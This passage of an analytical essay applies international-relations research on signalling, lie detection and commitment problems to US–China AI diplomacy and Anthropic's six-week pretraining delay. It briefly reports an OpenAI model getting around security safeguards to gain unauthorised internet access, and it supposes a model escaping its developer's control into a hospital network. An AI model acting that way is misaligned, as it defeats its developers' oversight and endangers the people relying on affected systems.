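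A leader's face and voice are harder to classify as indices or signals. Many leaders treat them as indices because they assume that nobody can fully control them. If that is right, meeting a counterpart in person provides strong evidence of their intentions. But if a practised politician can control their face and voice, these are only signals, and friendliness in a meeting is no better evidence than friendliness in an official statement.

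### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

In May 1988, President Ronald Reagan told a reporter that he thought the Cold War was over. Eighteen months later, five days after the Berlin Wall fell, US intelligence agencies still described the intentions of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact as hostile and warned that it might attack Western Europe without provocation. Yarhi-Milo's archival study helps explain how one government could reach both views.

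She compared three theories of how observers judge an adversary. Under the capabilities thesis, they look at its weapons, so a build-up suggests hostility and a reduction reassures. Under the behaviour thesis, they look at other costly actions, such as invading a weaker country, leaving an international body or signing an arms treaty. Observers who judge by behaviour should therefore change their views when the adversary signs an arms treaty, while those who judge by capabilities should change theirs when the weapons disappear.

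Yarhi-Milo's own theory, the selective attention thesis, is that leaders and intelligence agencies judge an adversary's intentions from different evidence. Leaders notice evidence that fits their expectations and their theories about how the adversary works. They also give great weight to vivid evidence, meaning evidence that is concrete, personal and emotionally involving. Intelligence agencies judge intentions from the adversary's weapons because they put most of their resources into tracking weapons.

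For each of her three cases, Yarhi-Milo checked whether officials' views changed when the adversary's forces or actions changed. She then checked which evidence the officials cited, both in private and in public.

| Case | Political leaders relied on | Intelligence assessments relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany, 1934–39 | Some German actions, Hitler's assurances and personal impressions | The pace of German rearmament |
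| Carter and the Soviet Union, 1977–80 | Soviet interventions abroad, which advisers read differently | The balance of nuclear and conventional forces |
| Reagan and the Soviet Union, 1985–88 | Soviet actions and impressions of Gorbachev | Soviet forces and the economy behind them |

President Jimmy Carter and his advisers show how much expectations affect judgments of another party's intentions. When Soviet and Cuban forces backed Ethiopia in early 1978, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser and the most suspicious of the group, saw the move as part of a larger Soviet plan. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought Moscow was exploiting an opportunity. Carter wavered between these views until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, which convinced him that it was expansionist. Vance thought the invasion was mainly defensive and did not change his view of Soviet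 aims. None of the three cited the Soviet arms build-up as evidence of those aims, although it would have helped Brzezinski's case. Even the table Brzezinski gave Carter in February 1978, which sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant, did not mention military forces.

The intelligence agencies also disagreed about Soviet aims, but they all based their arguments on estimates of Soviet military strength. Agencies that thought Soviet forces were strong expected aggression, and agencies that thought those forces were weaker expected moderation. George Tenet, a later director of the Central Intelligence Agency, said that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them."

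Analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle, assuming certain Soviet intentions when they estimated Soviet capabilities and then using those estimates as evidence of Soviet intentions. In the 1980s they overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending, and partly as a result they overstated Soviet hostility. An agency that estimates a rival's AI programme could easily make the same mistake. It might assume that the rival is racing, project a large stock of chips on that basis, and then cite that projection as proof that the rival is racing.

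Yarhi-Milo did not measure how accurate the observers' judgments were, because that would have required knowing what Soviet and German leaders privately intended. All three cases involve Western democracies judging undemocratic adversaries, because archives elsewhere do not reveal enough, so the cases provide no direct evidence of how Xi or China's intelligence services judge Washington. The British case is less clear than the American ones. The Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the military chiefs may have concentrated on weapons simply because that was their job. The theory predicts that hawks will resist reassurance, but it cannot predict when anyone will change their mind.

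Other research supports the part about expectations. *The Price of Peace* used two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to study how the American public interprets costly signals. Respondents' existing beliefs influenced how they read the signals, which suggests that the tendency is not limited to a few famous statesmen.

### Chamberlain on Hitler, Reagan on Gorbachev

Chamberlain met Hitler three times in September 1938, during the crisis over the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia that Hitler was demanding. Hitler assured him that he did not intend to occupy the rest of the country if they could agree on the Sudetenland. Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, but that "here was a man who could be relied upon". He told the Cabinet that he had gained some personal influence over Hitler. Some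 sceptical ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence of his intentions.

They were right. In May 1938, Hitler had signed a directive stating his decision to smash Czechoslovakia by force, and in March 1939 German troops occupied Prague. Chamberlain then told his sister that he could not negotiate with a man who had broken all his promises.

Reagan and Gorbachev held four summits between November 1985 and May 1988. Reagan wrote that the chemistry between them had produced something very close to a friendship. His trust looks justified in hindsight, since Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989 without sending in troops.

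Both men came away from their meetings believing that they could trust the other leader. Hitler and Gorbachev both made a good impression, so the impression was little help in telling them apart. Two cases cannot show how often such impressions are right, and historians chose these two because so much depended on them.

The rest of the evidence differed much more. A month after the first summit, Reagan still thought that Gorbachev was dedicated to traditional Soviet goals. He changed his mind gradually, as the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal on intermediate-range missiles, began to leave Afghanistan and moved towards political reform. Reagan also gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and some of them began to receive exit permits, which he could check name by name. Chamberlain's other evidence pointed the opposite way. Germany had sent troops into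 the Rhineland in 1936, arguably in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, and had annexed Austria in March 1938. Chamberlain interpreted both as the acts of a man with limited aims.

Having little contact with the other side's leaders does not guarantee good judgement of their intentions. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, had much less contact with Soviet leaders than Reagan did. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviet Union had given up its long-term aggressive aims.

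Good rapport can also distort later judgements. Carter met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in Vienna in June 1979 and told Congress that they had gained "a better sense of each other as leaders and as men". When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan six months later, Carter took Brezhnev's explanation as an insult to his intelligence. Vance, who took it less personally, barely revised his view of Soviet aims. Chamberlain lost confidence in Hitler just as suddenly in March 1939, but with far better reason.

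### Can a meeting reveal sincerity?

Todd Hall and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in *The Personal Touch* (2012) that leaders treat their personal impressions as evidence of sincerity, which is hard to dispute given the examples of Chamberlain and Reagan. Marcus Holmes goes further in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018) and argues that meeting in person can actually help leaders understand each other's intentions. He draws on research suggesting that people understand others partly by simulating them, with the help of mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a person acts and when that person watches someone else do the same thing. In a meeting, leaders can observe things that a letter can't convey, including small facial movements that are difficult to control. In Jervis's terms, Holmes thinks a face can be an index. Neuroscientists dispute how much mirror neurons contribute to understanding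 intentions, but Holmes's broader claim could be true even if he is wrong about them.

Experiments on lie detection are much less encouraging. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). Without special training or equipment, the judges correctly told lies from truths 54 per cent of the time on average, when guessing would give 50. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies and believed 61 per cent of the true statements. Police officers and others who deal with liars professionally did no better than anyone else. People also tended to regard someone they had interacted with as honest, a bias that could mislead negotiators who meet in person.

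The judges caught only 47 per cent of the lies, so they believed 53 per cent of false statements, compared with 61 per cent of true ones. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.15.

likelihood ratio of seeming honest = 0.61 / 0.53 = 1.15

In the earlier inspection example, the negotiator began with a 0.6 probability that State B was sincere and raised it to 0.82 after B let inspectors in. If B's president had merely seemed honest, the estimate would have risen to 0.63. If the president had seemed dishonest, it would have fallen to 0.55. A leader who is certain of a counterpart's sincerity after one dinner is claiming to judge sincerity far better than the people in the experiments did.

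Leaders might be somewhat better at detecting lies than the judges in laboratory studies. Most liars in those studies are strangers to the judge, speak briefly and lose little if they are caught. The judge usually cannot ask questions and has no background information to check their statements against. A president has been briefed, meets the same counterpart several times and can ask about statements made months earlier. A counterpart lying about matters of national importance may also be more nervous than a student lying in an experiment.

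However, other differences favour the liar. Heads of government have usually spent decades learning to seem sincere, and they rehearse with their staff. When they speak through interpreters, the listener hears their tone of voice before learning what they said. High stakes may not make lies much easier to detect, because Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, and an honest negotiator has that motive too. The experiments also mostly concern statements that are already true or false when made, whereas a promise is about future conduct.

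Outside the laboratory, people seem to catch lies mainly through information from third parties, physical evidence and confessions. Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues found this in *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002) by asking people to recall lies they had discovered. People often learned of the lie well after the conversation. Diplomats can also use third parties and physical evidence, so their advantage over laboratory judges probably comes less from watching the other person's face than from asking questions and checking the answers.

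### Trump, Xi and the heads of AI companies

When Trump landed in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi was waiting at the airport. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi had not done this for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two men hugged, and Trump called Xi his friend.

Beijing had a reason to be warm toward Trump whether it meant to keep its promises about AI or break them. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), called Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping further American export controls. The hug was therefore about equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it is little evidence of Beijing's intentions on AI, even if Xi is genuinely fond of Trump.

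Xi was cooler in Washington two months earlier. The Straits Times' *Trump hails their 'great friendship', but does Xi feel the same?* (2026) describes him responding to Trump's talk of friendship with a more formal tone and with Beijing's red lines on AI, Taiwan and Iran. Earlier that month, Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) had argued that Beijing was focusing on its long-term competitive position against the United States rather than on breakthroughs with Trump. The red lines are probably more useful to an American negotiator than displays of warmth, because they at least identify what China says it will not give up.

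Xi faces a similar problem in judging Trump, because other officials also shape American policy. Scott Bessent and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, sat beside Trump in Shenzhen, and their departments had helped to draft the latest restrictions on China's access to technology. Xi could read Trump's feelings perfectly and still be surprised by the next export control. But *Why the Trump-Xi relationship may be the weakest link in US-China ties* (Magnier, 2026) quotes Evan Medeiros, a former China director at the National Security Council, as saying after the Beijing summit in May that "Donald Trump runs China policy". Medeiros may be right about summits, but the new curbs suggest that he overstated Trump's control over technology policy. A promise about military AI would also depend on the armed forces, whatever the president intended.

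Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge" they would never have a problem. Taken literally, this assurance lasts only until January 2029, when Trump's term ends. CNA's *Trump, Xi meet in Washington* (2026) reports that analysts asked whether the summits could build a relationship less dependent on the two men. David Shambaugh, a scholar of Chinese politics, wrote in China-US Focus' *A Turning Point?* (2026) that the personal ties were warm but that much institutional work remained.

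Reagan's lists suggest that Trump would do better to make specific requests of Xi at the Miami summit than to try again to read his character. He could ask for a shared sentence on military decisions, or for the name of the office that will answer incident messages, and his staff could check the result within weeks. Even if Xi refused, they would learn more from the refusal than from his manner at dinner.

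There is much less evidence about how officials judge the heads of AI companies. Yarhi-Milo's method depends on government archives that open decades later, and nobody has comparable records of what regulators privately thought of chief executives. The lie detection results probably apply to executives too, since people who regularly persuade investors are unlikely to be easier to read than students. An executive can also leave before a promise is due. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned abruptly in November 2026, shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. Any official whose confidence in Nvidia rested on having met Huang would have had to assess his successor from scratch.

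## Signals that are costly to send

A costly signal is an act that a party intending to cheat would lose too much by imitating. Cheap talk carries no penalty for the speaker, whether or not it is true, so a dishonest government can say everything an honest one says. Most of the warmth shown in Shenzhen was cheap talk or close to it.

Spending a lot of money isn't enough to make an act a costly signal. Suppose State B, which has promised to keep its AI training under a compute threshold for a year, spends $50 million on an international conference about AI safety. If foreign trust is worth billions to B even when it plans to cheat, B will pay for the conference either way, and the delegates will learn nothing new about its plans.

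### How large the cost has to be

Say that being trusted is worth 10 to a sincere B and 6 to a cheating B, in billions of dollars. The sincere B might gain more because it enjoys the agreement for years, while the cheating B enjoys it only until somebody catches it. B can perform some act that costs *c* and would persuade everyone that it is sincere. A sincere B will do this if *c* is no more than 10, and a cheating B won't bother if *c* is more than 6. The act therefore tells the two apart when

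cheat's gain from being trusted < cost ≤ sincere party's gain from being trusted

which here means 6 < *c* ≤ 10. At a cost of 7, a sincere B comes out 3 ahead and a cheating B would lose 1, so only the sincere B acts. Game theorists call this a separating outcome. At a cost of 4, the sincere B gains 6 and the cheating B still gains 2. Both act, and observers learn nothing. At a cost of 12 neither would act, so observers would learn nothing from B's inaction either.

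Real negotiators don't know these gains. Suppose they believe that every sincere state gains $10 billion, but that cheats' gains are spread evenly between $4 billion and $12 billion. A cost of $7 billion then deters three-eighths of the cheats, while the other five-eighths and all the sincere states pay it. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.625, or 1.6, so if B pays, a prior of 0.6 that B is sincere rises to about 0.71.

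If the gains were reversed, so that trust was worth 10 to a cheat and 6 to a sincere party, the signal would have to cost more than 10 to deter the cheat but no more than 6 for the sincere party to send it, which is impossible. A signal that cost 7 would be worse than useless, because only cheats would send it.

The reversed case is probably common in AI. B gets its rival's restraint whether or not it is sincere, but if it cheats, it also keeps training, perhaps long enough to take a decisive lead. If a state expects to gain that much by cheating, its willingness to spend large sums is weak evidence that it is sincere.

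A party can signal sincerity through an act that would hurt a cheat more than a sincere party. If B admits inspectors, a sincere B might lose 2 from disruption and exposed commercial secrets, while a cheating B might lose 12 because the inspectors would find the forbidden training run. With the reversed gains of 6 for a sincere B and 10 for a cheating B, the sincere B would end up 4 ahead and the cheating B 2 behind. The signal would fail if B could hide the training run at a secret site, as in the earlier inspection example.

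Economists know this idea from Michael Spence's 1973 work on hiring, in which an employer can learn something from a qualification because weaker candidates find it harder to earn. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of entrepreneurship and hiring, points out that generative AI makes such signals much easier to produce. AI governance has the same problem. A few years ago, a 200-page safety plan suggested that a company employed people who had thought about safety. Now a careless company can have a model write one in an afternoon, so a regulator would learn more by questioning the staff in person.

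### Four ways to pay

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands by arranging to be penalised later if they go back on a promise or threat, usually by making it in front of voters who would punish a retreat. These penalties are called audience costs. Leaders sink costs by spending money at the start, for example on mobilising troops, that they cannot recover whatever happens next. In Fearon's game models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

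A public pledge can make future cheating less attractive if breaking the pledge would be humiliating. Money that B spends on a testing laboratory in January may reveal something about B's attitude at the time, but it does not make cheating in October any less attractive. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this difference between binding oneself to an intention and revealing it, which scholars had often confused.

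Governments differ in how well they can bind themselves with public promises. *Domestic Institutions and Credible Signals* measures the capacity to create audience costs by whether alternative rulers are available and how hard it is to mobilise against the incumbent. This capacity varies among autocracies as well as between autocracies and democracies. Xi has no obvious challenger, and organising against him is very risky for Chinese citizens, so on this measure his public promises bind him less than an elected leader's would. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI binds him even less, because Beijing has not told the Chinese public about it. American voters could punish a president for breaking a promise about AI, but few of them would notice a training run slightly above a compute threshold.

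Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, later added instalment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two types. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The types differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes the amount.

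| Type | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Only a sender that backs down pays | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, in stages | None on payments already due | Tools that account for the use of chips in data centres |
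| Reducible costs | At the start | The sender can earn some of the money back | Investment in more interpretable models |

Instalment costs are useful because partners get a warning when a government stops meeting them. If B reports its chip use every month but sends no report in August, the other side can ask why in September. The reducible example is weaker, because a company that builds more interpretable models (ones whose inner workings people can understand) may earn the money back from customers who like them, whether or not it keeps any promise. A better example might be a deposit that B pays to a neutral bank and recovers in parts, one for each month that inspectors find it in compliance. If B planned to cheat, it would expect to lose most of the deposit, so the cost would fall mainly on cheats, as the reversed case requires.

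CSET's case studies covered military AI and autonomy, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' releases of large language models. In the study of companies, CSET counted the long account of risks and tests that OpenAI published with GPT-4 as a costly signal, but concluded that the earlier rush to release ChatGPT had overshadowed it. CSET also counted Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until a rival's chatbot was on the market as a costly signal. The comparison reflected poorly on OpenAI, whose board included Toner at the time.

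CSET concluded that Washington had sent a strong message about its values on democratic AI, but risked accusations of hypocrisy and a breach with partners who did not share those values. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also concludes more generally that some signals are unintentional, that companies may count costs differently from governments, and that public and private messages can be powerful when they agree. These are sensible readings of a few cases, but they do not measure how far any signal changed a rival government's mind.

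### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this and other actions as a "demonstration of our belief" in the rules he wants Congress to pass. Anthropic would use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it.

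The delay combines several of the four types. The six weeks are a sunk cost, because Anthropic cannot get them back. The announcement ties the company's hands, because an employee could embarrass it by revealing that the run had started in December. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in recent months. Their absence from those teams is an instalment cost, which the company bears for as long as the absence lasts.

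It is harder to say how much Anthropic is giving up overall. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, cites a footnote where Amodei says that smaller-scale research continues and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened. For a company worth more than a trillion dollars, that is a gain of tens of billions. Other news could have moved the price, and Anthropic couldn't have been sure of the rise beforehand. Still, if investors reward announcements like this one, a company that cared only about its share price would make them too.

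Readers on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), quickly proposed other explanations. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time and chips on later stages of training anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up almost nothing by pausing. Signals of restraint are generally hard to judge because what the sender gives up depends on what it would otherwise have done, and outsiders rarely see the original schedule. An internal plan from October showing that pretraining was due to start in November, with chips reserved for it, would be better evidence than the announcement.

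Another commenter suggested that American companies had become less worried about Chinese competitors because they had made their models harder to distil, and that OpenAI had already slowed down by about as much. Anthropic was also under pressure from critics. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Amodei (2026) had added to the pressure by writing in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Two months later, people could reasonably ask what his own company had slowed.

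None of these explanations rules out sincerity, and the comparison with OpenAI makes Anthropic's delay slightly better evidence of it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training in September after one of its models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Almost any company would want to look careful after that, so OpenAI's delay is weaker evidence of how it behaves when nothing has gone wrong. Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted Anthropic's delay.

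Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week delay and found that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they think the model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). This figure measures the benefit to safety rather than the cost to Anthropic, since a company can lose a lot of sales by launching late without changing when anyone builds a dangerous model. But the two are connected here because Anthropic keeps doing research during the delay. It therefore probably loses less ground to its rivals than "six weeks" suggests, and a less sincere company could accept the same delay.

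An analyst might guess that a company willing to hold back even when it hurts would have announced such a delay with probability 0.6, and a company mainly protecting its image with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises a prior of 0.5 that Anthropic is the first kind of company to 0.67. If it then emerged that Anthropic had no run ready to start in November, the probability for the image-conscious company might rise to 0.5, and the estimate would drop to about 0.55. The delay is some evidence of Anthropic's intentions, but not enough to settle what it would do if a pause meant losing the lead.

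Anthropic's other promise could be more informative to outsiders. The company says it will not use each model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training that model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026), a critic of the company, found the period so short that it nearly left him speechless. Yet the AI Futures Project estimates that the wait, if Anthropic maintained it throughout the period of rapid AI progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

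These delays add up to much more than 2 or 3 days because Anthropic would wait again with every new frontier model. Each delay would also set the company back further as AI did a larger share of the research. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment, so the company can drop it without breaking its word. If Anthropic keeps waiting after a rival has overtaken it, that will be stronger evidence of its intentions than anything it announced in November.

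### The chip curbs before Shenzhen

Two weeks before Amodei's announcement, Washington took a costly step whose meaning was much less clear. On 16 November, as Trump began the trip that would take him to Shenzhen, his administration further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips (*US to curb China's access to AI chips*, The Straits Times, 2026). According to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the Commerce Department saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion to China. Data centres anywhere would need American licences to sell large amounts of computing power from such chips to companies headquartered in China.

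Beijing could read the rule as proof that Washington meant to hold China back however friendly the two presidents were. Its Foreign Ministry said the curbs "run counter to the common understandings between the two countries" (Deccan Chronicle, *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit*, 2026). Beijing could also read them as a bargaining move, because the deadline for a minerals deal was approaching (Stan, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, 2026) and Washington may have wanted something it could concede in the talks.

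The timing may instead have had more to do with Washington than with Beijing. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) describes divisions inside the administration over chip sales and public scrutiny of the Commerce Department's role in regulating them. Investigators had been looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into the diversion of chips to China. Earlier in November, Bessent had challenged the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in the White House Situation Room. A department under such pressure might issue a strict rule as soon as it was ready, without intending it as a signal to Xi.

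Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that US officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response. An administration willing to trade its chip controls for a smooth summit would probably have waited a week. The timing is therefore some evidence that Washington would not give up the controls easily, though much weaker evidence if Commerce chose the date without consulting Trump.

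The same chip curbs are very weak evidence of whether the United States will keep its promise to involve humans in military decisions. A government would want to keep advanced chips from a rival's army whether it meant to keep that promise or break it, so the likelihood ratio for that question is close to 1. Beijing could easily mistake the curbs for evidence of American bad faith on everything. Americans could make the opposite mistake and assume Beijing would see the curbs as routine because they closed an existing loophole.

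### When the receiver has already decided

Sceptics of costly signals say that people interpret them to fit what they already believe. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which discusses how AI companies could show good intentions, says that a signal works only if its audience takes it to mean what the sender intended. Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) found in controlled experiments on sunk costs that senders and receivers treated them differently.

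The best evidence from real politicians is a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, reported in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018). The experiment presented participants with hypothetical situations, varied the details at random and compared the answers, to test whether Fearon's two kinds of signal changed how likely a leader seemed to stand firm in a dispute. Both kinds did, among the politicians and among members of the public who took part. But the politicians differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and these differences were explained by their general views on foreign policy but not by their military or political experience.

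Prior beliefs therefore affected how politicians read the signals but did not make the signals useless. The result is a limited guide to AI negotiations because answering a questionnaire is easier than deciding whether to trust an enemy. The experiment was also about standing firm, whereas a party to an AI agreement usually has to show that it will hold back. A suspicious politician might believe a rival's threat but dismiss its concessions.

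Prior beliefs do more damage when they also determine how someone explains the evidence. A Chinese official who is sure that Anthropic wants to help the United States win will notice that part of the delay is for protecting model weights, and that China is among those most likely to steal them. In his essay, Amodei also opposes letting authoritarian states build AI first and supports maintaining export controls. The official could reasonably conclude that a company trying to beat China would have done the same, and so wouldn't revise their estimate of Anthropic's intentions.

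A sender can address this by asking what the other side would find convincing before choosing a signal. CSET recommends that governments include costly signals in tabletop exercises and in dialogues with allies and competitors, so that each side can learn what the other assumes. If Beijing believes that Washington cares only about its lead, the United States has to give up some of that lead to send a convincing signal. Lifland proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", before trying to negotiate a slowdown. That would sacrifice far more than a six-week delay to one training run, and Beijing would find it harder to explain away. But if Beijing did explain it away, the United States would have given up part of its lead and gained little trust. Pausing one kind of research for a month would risk less and show whether the Chinese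 side was paying attention.

### What cheap talk can do

Costly signals are not always necessary. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little) lists a common interest as a separate reason to listen to someone who is trying to influence you. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. Costless messages can be more precise when the two parties' interests are closer, according to the summary of their result in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024).

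Suppose Washington uses the US–China incident channel to alert Beijing that an American model has escaped its developer's control. Washington knows how serious the incident is on a scale from 0 to 100, but Beijing knows only that every level is equally likely. Beijing wants its response to match the true level, while Washington wants a response 10 points milder.

Washington can credibly say whether the incident is above or below 70, but it cannot credibly report an exact number, because Beijing would expect it to understate the level by 10 points. If Beijing hears "below 70", it responds at 35, the average for that range. If it hears "above 70", it responds at 85. At a true level of 80, Washington would like a response of 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it tells the truth. At 60 it would like 50, which is closer to 35, so it tells the truth then too. At exactly 70, it has no preference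 between the two reports.

Washington could credibly distinguish up to five levels of seriousness if it wanted a response only 2 points milder than Beijing did, but Beijing would learn nothing from its words if the gap were 25 points or more. Words alone are therefore well suited to emergencies that both governments want to contain, but not to a contest in which one side's loss is the other's gain.

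A government's statements about its own intentions are harder to believe than its statements about an incident. *Strategic Symbolic Politics* (2020), which examines costless gestures in American politics, explains that every kind of sender appears to want to claim that it shares its audience's preferences. Beijing should therefore give more weight to Washington's report that a model has entered a hospital network than to its claim that it wants AI to be safe for everyone.

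Hearing from more than one sender can also help. Trager cites work by Marco Battaglini showing that when several issues are at stake and more than one sender reports on them, a receiver can in principle learn everything the senders know. For example, Beijing may hear about an escaped model both from Washington, which wants a mild response, and from a security company, which has reason to make the incident sound worse because it wants to sell its services.

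## Why a sincere promise may not be kept

Suppose State B sends convincing signals in January, and a negotiator correctly concludes that it intends to keep its one-year training limit. B can still break the limit in October, even though its promise was sincere. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this a commitment problem, in which two states would both gain from a deal but cannot rely on it because at least one of them will later have an incentive to break it.

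In a commitment problem, a state signs without planning to break its promise, so no stolen document could reveal a planned breach, as one could with a deceiver. Fearon's models assume that states understand each other's motives perfectly, yet the states still distrust each other because of the position they will be in later. Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russian leaders might have wished to promise that they would never press Austria too hard in the Balkans. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive Russian policy, which would have tempted Russia to pursue one. Fearon thinks the promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

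### Shifts in power

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. A state that is weak now but will soon be strong has to promise its rival future concessions to prevent an attack. Once it is strong, it will no longer want to make them. The rival can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

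In a simple version of Powell's model, two patient states fight if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of winning a war, and *d* is the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the growing state's chance of winning has to jump by more than 0.25 to make its rival attack. A slower rise leaves room for a deal.

Powell finds the same pattern in coups and civil wars, where a group uses its power before losing it. A state that expects to fall behind in AI might do something less drastic than attack, such as abandoning a training limit while it can still catch up. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, uses Fearon's argument to warn of a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

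A concession can itself shift the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny Finnish islands to help defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it feared he would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Advanced chips pose a similar problem. If Washington relaxed its export controls in return for a Chinese promise about AI safety, China would keep the chips even if it later broke the promise.

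### How much the future has to matter

States often keep agreements that nobody can enforce because they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose that the United States and China decide each year whether to keep a training limit, and that a breach by either ends the agreement for good. Each side's payoff in a given year is one of these:

- *T*, the temptation, if it breaks the limit while the other side keeps it
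- *R*, the reward, if both keep it
- *P*, the punishment, if neither keeps it

A state that keeps the limit while the other breaks it gets even less than *P*, but the calculation below does not use that payoff. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff next year, and lies between 0 and 1. *Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, also interprets δ as the probability that the game continues for another round.

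keep the limit: *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − δ)

break it now: *T* + δ*P* + δ²*P* + … = *T* + δ*P* / (1 − δ)

Keeping the limit pays at least as well as breaking it when

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

The chapter's example has *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, so the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If *T* is raised to 20, to represent a breach that could win a decisive lead in AI, the threshold becomes 17/19, or about 0.89. If δ is the chance that the relationship survives another year, the parties need to expect it to last an average of two years in the first case and nine and a half in the second.

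Even a δ of 0.89 may be too low. The calculation assumes that the cheat gets 20 once and then 1 every year after, but a decisive lead might keep producing gains. If the cheat could expect 3 or more every year after its breach, it would lose nothing by breaking the agreement in those years, and no δ below 1 would deter it.

### Where the model fails for AI

The model has two players, but a real AI limit would have many more parties, as well as outsiders. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO, with other states still free to build powerful models. If an outsider acquired enough chips to compete, both the United States and China might abandon the limit even though neither had cheated.

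The players also see each other's moves at the end of every round. If a breach took two years to discover, the cheater would collect the temptation payoff twice, and the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.71 in the original example and from 0.89 to 0.95 with the decisive lead. Finding a hidden training run sooner would depend on verification methods that may go out of date.

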